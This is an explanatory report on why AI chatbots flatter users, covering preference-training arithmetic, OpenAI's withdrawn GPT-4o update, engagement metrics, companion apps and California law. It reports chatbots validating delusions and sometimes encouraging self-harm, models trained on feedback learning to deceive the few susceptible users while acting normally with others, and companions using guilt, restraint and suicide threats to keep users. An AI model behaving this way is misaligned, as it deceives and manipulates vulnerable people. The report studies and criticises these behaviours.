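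The general chatbot did not do as well, which is a first hint that method matters, not just attention from a chatbot. The evidence is limited because each group had only about 15 students, and positive language is not the same as fewer symptoms. A chatbot that teaches calming exercises may simply prompt people to write more calmly.

We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether warmth, technique or attention explains the gains. A company that sells a friendly general chatbot shouldn't cite Therabot's results as evidence for its own product, since the two may have only friendliness in common.

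### Grand claims in delusional conversations

The most serious harm from uncritical support appears in the chat logs of people who developed delusions. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, one of whom died by suicide. Several of the users believed they had made great scientific discoveries or awakened a conscious AI.

The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, an extreme form of inflated praise, in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The researchers also counted sycophancy more broadly and found it in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but that category includes summarising what the user has said. Therapists do that too, so the 37.5% figure is the better measure of flattery.

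The chatbots' sympathetic replies were not always safe. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

These figures, including the 37.5%, come from conversations that had already gone badly wrong, so they don't describe what a typical user sees. They also can't show how common such conversations are or how many users develop delusions. The participants or their families had reported harm, many came through a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, the study can't show whether the praise caused the delusions or the users' grand claims drew out the praise. An LLM did most of the labelling and agreed only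 moderately with human raters. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model.

Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. Aquilina and colleagues created 30 imaginary users and ran matched conversations in which each user was distressed, with or without a delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. Agreement with delusions is therefore not inevitable, and better instructions can reduce it in some weaker models.

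The simulations also help distinguish validating a user's feelings from accepting their premises. When the user was delusional, the longer a model went on accepting their premises, the less likely it was to recommend help. This pattern did not appear when the user was in ordinary distress. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer recommendations of help in both cases, so even a chatbot that validates only feelings has to notice when a user needs help beyond sympathy.

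### Seeing the flattery and still feeling its pull

Informed users may still be affected by a chatbot's approval. Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 US adults who already used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Several called the chatbot a "yes-man" or described its flattery as "glazing", and many had written instructions telling it to stop. One still felt she could easily have been drawn in if she had been in a worse state. Another, who had built a romantic persona, knew he was talking to a program but said his heart rate still went up.

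Eighteen volunteers can't show how many users feel this way. They also described real benefits, since some couldn't afford therapy and others didn't want to burden their friends. But their accounts suggest that warnings and custom instructions are weak protection. Users had to keep asking the chatbot to disagree with them, which is hardest when they are distressed and most want to hear that they are right.

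## Finding the cause in training on user approval

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between replies, so people's taste for approval can shape a chatbot before any customer uses it. Most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed think this preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Mathematically, it could turn a mild taste for flattery among raters into a strong tendency to flatter in the model. A particular product may still flatter users for other reasons, such as the vendor's instructions.

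### The steps of preference training

Developers first train a model to predict text and to imitate good replies. Preference training then usually takes three steps:

1. People read two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, called a reward, which is higher for replies that people are more likely to choose.
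3. The chatbot writes many replies and the reward model scores them. The developers' software then adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies.

The usual link between choices and rewards is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the chance that a person prefers A is:

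P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here e is about 2.718. Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and the formula gives it as:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

A chatbot trained only to raise its reward may drift into odd replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and train the chatbot to maximise:

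average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance (technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of different replies have shifted, and β is the weight of the penalty. The chatbot that does best by this rule gives each reply with the probability:

new probability = original probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more the reward can change the chatbot. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum.

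### How a 60% preference becomes an 86% habit

Suppose a chatbot can answer a message with a flattering reply or a plain one, and the two are equally good in every other way. Raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. Its reward is then higher by:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by:

e^(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 58

If the original model flattered 10% of the time, its odds of flattering were 10 to 90, or 0.11. The new odds are about 6.4, so the chatbot now flatters about 86% of the time. Users will get the plain reply only about one time in seven, although raters chose it in four comparisons out of ten.

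The result depends heavily on the numbers, as the table shows.

| Raters who choose flattery | Penalty weight | Flattery before training | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 10% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 1% | 37% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2% |

Preference training amplifies whatever raters like, so it would almost eliminate flattery if 60% of them preferred plain replies.

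The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' taste exactly, that this taste is the same for every message, that nothing else affects the reward, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier and combines several rewards, so the increase could be much smaller. An assessor also can't tell whether a penalty weight of 0.1 is weak or strong without knowing the size of the rewards.

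Comparisons of single replies also can't show whether raters would tire of the compliments. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of the friendlier chatbots faded, but a reward model trained on first impressions would keep giving friendlier replies higher scores.

### Early evidence from ratings

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined whether raters favour sycophantic replies. It found sycophancy in five assistants from three companies. It also analysed the human choices used in training on approval, and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and selecting replies for a high reward sometimes made them less truthful.

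The researchers concluded that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They also found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that these judgments are not the only cause.

The assistants of 2023 are long out of date, but one of the study's tests still finds the same problem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini arguments, mathematical work and poems to comment on. They then added a sentence about the user's relationship to the work and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which of the two comments was more positive. Leaving out ties, the added sentence made the comment more positive in these shares of cases:

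| What the user added | More positive comment |
|---|---|
| That they really liked the work | 94.7% |
| That they had written it | 79.5% |
| That they had not written it | 45.6% |
| That they really disliked it | 2.2% |

If the model had judged only the work, each figure would have been close to 50%. The percentages show that a current model still fits its praise to what the user wants to hear. They don't show how much the praise changed, because a small change in tone counts as much as a large one.

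Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more direct form of training on approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained fairly small models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful or dishonest replies. The models learned to manipulate these users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else.

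The experiment used simulated users, so it can't establish how often this happens in a commercial product. It still gives assessors a reason not to rely on the average conversation, because a companion could give accurate feedback to 98 people out of 100 and its worst flattery to the two who respond to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a commercial product started on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company finished the release on Friday the 25th, watched early reactions over the weekend, and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

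OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on "short-term feedback" and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company had meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive, and instead got replies that were supportive but insincere.

OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on 2 May and describes a problem wider than flattery. The model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The explanation also gives more detail about the training, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal determines what the chatbot learns.

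The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering reply 0.2 less reward than a plain one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training would cut a 10% habit of flattery to 1.5%. Now suppose a thumbs-up signal gives the flattering reply 0.3 more reward than the plain one. The main signal still gives flattery less reward, but the flattering reply comes out 0.1 ahead overall, and training would raise the habit from 10% to 23%.

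OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs data. The update also included newer training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the fault may have come from the combination. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* points to a system prompt change, noticed by two commentators, that may also have contributed. The episode is therefore good evidence that training on approval can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

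The tests before release also failed. OpenAI had run four kinds of check:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | None of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |

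According to the newsletter Interconnects, such a review involves hundreds of signals, which may explain why a few testers' unease had little influence. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it measured approval partly with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons used in training. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups should do well on such a test even if its replies are poor. A company that trains a tutor on students' ratings needs to check the result with a separate measure, such as teachers' judgements or marks on an exam taken without the tutor.

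### When approval and benefit diverge

Training on user approval can do harm when people approve of replies that don't help them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side, although those replies made them less willing to repair a conflict. Two studies from autumn 2026 compared such replies with an ordinary chatbot's behaviour.

Hall and Hart published an experiment with 438 people in *Computers in Human Behavior* (2026). Lee (2026) writes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, that participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

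People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more, felt more drawn to the chatbot and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts more fully, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of deeper thinking. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

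The challenging chatbot's advantage is less certain than it sounds. People may write more when someone disagrees with them simply because they have to defend themselves, and they can feel they have learned something when they haven't. As Lee notes, the experiment covered one conversation on one kind of subject and didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. Lee also reports the direction of the differences but not their size.

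Naveed and Fain measured more outcomes. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with three sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version was told to support the user and criticise only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even if that meant being inaccurate.

The first tests of the four versions used no human participants. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. Then 198 people wrote two emails, received comments from one of the versions, and revised their drafts. An LLM scored the emails from 0 to 5.

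| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after pressure | Average improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| No added instructions | 54% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The instructions barely affected what the model knew, but they had a huge effect on whether it stood by what it knew.

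Another 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then rated it from 1 to 5. The objective version was the least popular. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. People also found it less respectful than every other version, even though it had been instructed to be respectful.

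Approval was therefore higher where accuracy was lower, but the study doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers. The policy questions had no correct answers, and the researchers measured accuracy in separate tests that participants never saw. The instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

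The evidence that the unpopular version helped people more is weak. Participants who used it added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the final emails were no better. The difference in final marks between this version and the one without instructions was 0.03 points, and the plausible range (−0.13 to 0.18) rules out a large benefit. The unpopular version also lowered people's confidence in their opinions more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6%. This could be a benefit if they had been too confident, but nobody can check whether they were for a question about plastics.

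Approval also levelled off, as people didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without instructions. The groups had only about 50 people each, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra sycophancy didn't make a chatbot more popular. If this holds generally, training on approval would make a blunt model more agreeable but do little to make an already agreeable one more so. The constant 60% preference in the worked example would then be too simple, because raters' preference for flattery would weaken as replies became more flattering.

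### Other causes of flattery

A model can learn to flatter before preference training, when raters compare its replies. It first learns to predict text written by people, who often open a reply to a stranger's question with a compliment. Developers then train it on examples of ideal replies. At OpenAI, people write some of these and existing models write others, so a new model could learn to open with "Great question!" from an old one. Preference training then amplifies the habit, and the result depends on how common it was at the start. In the worked example, training with the same raters raised the rate of flattery from 10% to 86%, but from 1% to only 37%.

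System prompts can have an even more direct effect. Naveed and Fain tested four versions with identical training, so only the instructions can explain why one gave in to pressure so much more than another. A tutoring company can also produce flattery through a system prompt, without training a model. The platform in the Munich exam study, for instance, prompted GPT-4 to use positive, motivating language.

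System prompts often include a persona. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 endorsed users' accounts of events more often when told to act as a close friend than as a therapist. A company that promises users a friend should therefore expect the role alone to make the model agree with them somewhat more.

Memory may also contribute to sycophancy, since a chatbot that stores a user's opinions and ambitions has more to agree with and praise. OpenAI reported that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

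Some users also dislike flattery, which limits how much of it training on approval can explain. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user complained that every reply to a programming question began with praise for the question, and wanted to shout, "Just answer the damn question directly." Others took ChatGPT's closing offers of further help as attempts to keep them talking. But people who were isolated or dealing with trauma often looked for affirmation and found it helpful.

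The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts can't show how many users are annoyed. They do show that users disagree, which a single reward for everyone hides. In the worked example, people who enjoy compliments outnumber those who hate them by three to two, and both groups get a chatbot that flatters 86% of the time.

People who dislike flattery may object only to the obvious kind. Training on their ratings could remove "Beautiful question!" but leave replies that calmly present a user's weak argument as strong. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, users thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased, so they would have had no reason to mark those replies down.

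### Locating the cause in a product

Users in the Reddit study devised their own tests, such as putting the same question to ChatGPT and a rival, asking it again with a different slant, or pretending to be a different person. Noshin and colleagues also describe users who compared successive versions of ChatGPT, but memory is unreliable for this. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, although OpenAI withdrew the April update for sycophancy.

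An assessor can make these comparisons properly by changing one thing at a time. She needs a fixed set of weak essays, access to an older and a newer model, and a way to run each with and without the vendor's instructions. She should turn memory off. In this invented example, the figures are the share of 200 weak essays that received praise:

| Model | Without the vendor's instructions | With the vendor's instructions |
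|---|---|---|
| Older | 25% | 45% |
| Newer | 40% | 60% |

The vendor's instructions add 20 percentage points with either model, and the change of model adds 15 with or without the instructions. With 200 essays, each difference has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The vendor could cut the rate from 60% to 40% by removing its instructions. New instructions that put accuracy first might cut it further, since Naveed and Fain's objective version was less sycophantic than the same model without instructions. To test memory or a persona, the assessor would add it to the same set-up and rerun the essays.

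Fixing a fault with a prompt doesn't prove that a prompt caused it. OpenAI's new system prompt reduced much of the harm on the Sunday night, even though the company traced the problem to training.

Comparing different companies' models can show that the model matters, but not why. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which the same false statement was repeated to seven models throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed it. User pressure can't explain this range because it was the same for every model. The companies train their models with different texts, examples and raters, any of which could be responsible. Some models also switched between accepting and rejecting the statement, so an assessor needs many replies from each.

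Only the developer can separate the stages of training. It can run the essays through copies of the model saved before and after preference training. If the earlier copy already praised weak essays often, the cause lies at least partly in the text and examples the model imitated. The developer can also retrain the model without one of the reward signals. Testing three changes one at a time, such as OpenAI's new feedback signal, memory and newer data, covers only three of the eight possible combinations.

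The developer can also test the reward model directly, which takes less work. The developer takes several hundred replies, adds an undeserved compliment to a copy of each, and compares the scores. If the compliment usually raises the score, training will push the chatbot towards flattery unless another signal counteracts it. Human raters should then compare the same pairs. If they choose the version with the compliment 60% of the time, the reward model reflects their preference correctly, and the problem is using that preference as a training target. If they are evenly split, the reward model is wrong, perhaps because the better replies in its training data also happened to be more complimentary.

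## Finding the cause in engagement targets

A company could stop training its chatbot on users' ratings and still end up with one that flatters them. Many companies choose which version of a chatbot to release partly by engagement metrics, such as the number of messages sent, session length or the share of users who return. If people use a flattering version more, the company may release it even though nobody there intended to flatter users.

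### From revenue to the wording of a reply

The way a company earns money determines what it wants users to do, and managers pick a metric that stands for that behaviour. The company then runs an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the metric between the two groups. The winning version may differ from the losing one in its training or only in its system prompt.

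Suppose the company behind a companion app tests two system prompts on 50,000 users each, and prompt B has an extra line telling the companion to celebrate the user. A week later, 40.0% of users with prompt A and 40.8% with prompt B are still using the app. The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the gain is probably real, and among 10 million users, 80,000 more would stay. The test doesn't measure whether the compliments are true. If the company runs such tests every month, it could adopt a series of small increases in flattery, each too slight for a reviewer to notice.

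Different sources of revenue reward different behaviour:

| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | How a company might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Users who renew | Make the product more useful, or harder to give up |
| Advertising | More time in the app | Prolong conversations |
| Message limits | Users who run out of free messages and buy more | Encourage exchanges that take many messages |
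| Sales to schools | Schools that renew after looking at pupils' use and results | Teach better, or keep pupils logging in |

The last column is inferred from companies' incentives, and a company can also have opposing ones. For example, each reply costs money to generate, so a company that charges a fixed monthly fee has a reason to keep conversations short.

### What companies have disclosed

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described training for engagement in its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). The company trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to reject replies that were less likely to keep people talking. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who kept using the app, by more than 30%. The paper is good evidence that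 a company has selected replies for engagement, but Chai didn't measure whether those replies were more flattering.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

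The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that month was one of a handful of versions it had compared in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the update's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the update was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it.

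In this case, users returned more often to a flattering version, and OpenAI chose it despite its own experts' objections. But the return rate didn't cause the flattery, which OpenAI traced to its training on user feedback. Users also preferred the flattering version, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the return rate influenced the decision.

OpenAI stated in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return rates can't show whether people come back because a chatbot is useful or because it tells them they are right. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people became keener to return to a chatbot that told them they were right.

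An assessor can ask a vendor for the results of its recent A/B tests and for access to both versions from each test. She can then submit the same weak essays to every version. If the winning versions regularly praise the essays more than the losing ones do, the company's choice of metric is adding to the flattery. If they don't, the flattery probably has another cause, such as training that all the versions shared.

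### How companion apps respond to goodbye

A goodbye is a good moment to look for the influence of engagement targets, because the user wants to stop and the company may profit if they continue. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

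The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Shows adverts | Sells paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
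| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The first five apps average 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives this figure for all 1,200 farewells, but the rate is 31% when Flourish is included.

The result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. Two of the apps with adverts had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai also shows adverts and had the lowest rate of the five that sell extras, even though its developer had published a method for training chatbots to retain users. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of revenue from that of their other differences, so the table doesn't show that advertising causes manipulation.

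The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types and tested five of them in experiments. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and they received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

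| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the reply | Messages sent after the reply | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
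| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Continuing as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined two types. The separate experiment used a plainer neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now."

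All five types kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The promise of "one more thing" was the most effective, and people who received it sent about 16 times as many messages as those who received a neutral goodbye. That ratio is large mainly because hardly anyone replies to a neutral goodbye, but the promise did keep people for an extra 82 seconds.

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the longer stay after "one more thing". Anger was linked to more messages and words after every type of manipulative reply, but not to more time, perhaps because people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the increase in engagement.

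Another experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed that the promise raised curiosity, from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but not expected enjoyment, which stayed at about 57. The promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on the user having bonded with the companion.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Others objected, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" A metric that counts messages would record all of these responses as engagement. A company could therefore adopt a manipulative reply because it scored well, even though users kept writing only because they were annoyed or being polite.

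In the experiments, the software told people when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day, which matters more to a company than an extra minute. The audit can't show why the apps behaved as they did, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause was training, a developer's prompt or an unintended side effect. On Character.AI, for instance, users write many of the characters. The study is strong evidence that companions put emotional pressure on people who try to leave, but none of the six types is praise, so it can't show that companions flatter people for the same purpose.

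### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Interviews with people in long relationships with AI companions contain some hints about praise. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. All had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, and thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". The praise was inflated because nothing she had written showed that giving up was smart. She said such replies made her trust the companion more and ask for its judgement more often. Another participant turned to her companion more because she could count on it to take her side against her boyfriend.

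Other participants described different ways their companions held on to them. Some companions ended nearly every reply with a question. One repeatedly asked a user whether she really loved him. When another user tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself.

Chen and Hiniker call these relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest and not their own. The idea is older than AI companions. They give the example of a cartoon character in a children's app who urges the child to take some action.

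The woman whose companion had praised her for giving up described the closest link to revenue. Her app allowed a limited number of free messages a day. When they argued, the companion would block her and she would have to win him back, which quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The arguments may have earned the company money, but her account is not enough to show that anyone designed them for that purpose.

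The same caution applies to Chen and Hiniker's broader conclusion that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". They studied replies and users' experiences, not companies' decisions. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. Six of the 16 participants had relationships with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, whose makers don't sell them mainly as romantic partners. A model trained on many love stories could produce jealousy and pleading without any engagement target. The study also can't show how common the patterns are, because its participants were 16 volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships.

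### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

Users can also pressure a company directly to keep a flattering product. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users complained that the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. Their protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

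OpenAI then made its newer models friendlier. In October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could soon choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced intense competition. A memo linked to Turley's message set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

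The timing suggests that the growth target and the friendlier personalities were connected, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report any request in the memo for warmer or more flattering replies. Friendly replies can also be accurate.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them found the newer GPT-5.2 cold too.

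Complaints are a poor guide to what most users want, because a small group can be strongly attached to a product while the majority barely notices a change. In April 2025, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the flattery, and four months later other vocal users wanted a flattering model back. A company that softens its product's feedback for everyone because of such complaints may be serving the people who are most dependent on the product.

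### Usage targets in schools

A school pays for an AI tutor that its pupils use, so the vendor has to satisfy a buyer who doesn't receive the praise. Schools want better results, but those take months to measure, whereas a dashboard can show logins and minutes of use every week.

Getting pupils to use educational software is hard. Barshay describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use it as its makers recommend. Vendors try to raise use with features such as cheerful messages and streaks, which count how many days in a row a pupil has practised. A message such as "You've practised five days in a row" isn't inflated praise, but "You're a maths star!" is if the pupil has logged in five times and learned nothing.

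A study in Arizona suggests that a tutor can attract pupils in other ways. In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle schoolers had access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor. Half of them solved at least two problems a week. Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks they liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could also speak Spanish and other languages. Teachers chose the problems, which may also have helped.

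The choice of metric changes how successful the product looks. Only 6% of the pupils used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation, so by that measure it had the usual five-percent problem. Pupils who solved two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study didn't assign pupils to different amounts of practice, so the higher scorers may have been more motivated. But a target of two problems at least counts mathematics, whereas 30 minutes of use can include chatting with the avatar.

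The link between usage targets and inflated praise in tutoring is still an inference. The Goblins study did not test whether praise affected use. The tutor in the Munich exam study had instructions to be positive and motivating, but those instructions may have reflected a belief about good teaching rather than a usage target. The trial proposed earlier, which would vary only a tutor's praise, could test the link if it also recorded minutes of use. If inflated praise raised minutes but not unaided scores, a contract based on minutes would reward the vendor for inflating praise.

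### Trust, cancellations and lawsuits

Manipulation can also drive customers away. In the experiment with the imaginary app, clinging and restraining replies made people much more likely to say they would leave the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The replies about "one more thing" had none of these effects, even though people recognised them as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies that fear losing customers may therefore drop the crudest tactics but keep the most effective one. They could also keep flattery, since people often like it or don't notice it.

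Lawsuits allege harms that retention figures don't measure. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before his death. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A lawsuit's claims aren't findings, and these cases concern deaths, not ordinary overpraise. Still, the cases give companies a reason to check what happens to their most frequent users, whom engagement metrics count as successes.

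### What the laws cover

California has come closest to regulating praise itself. An early version of its companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Slot machines rely on unpredictable rewards, and occasional bursts of praise could work the same way.

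Legislators dropped that rule. The final text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for handling suicidal messages. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

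A second law, SB 1119, goes much further for children. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and California's governor signed it on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with users under 18:

- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
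- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for purchases as if they were necessary to keep the relationship going

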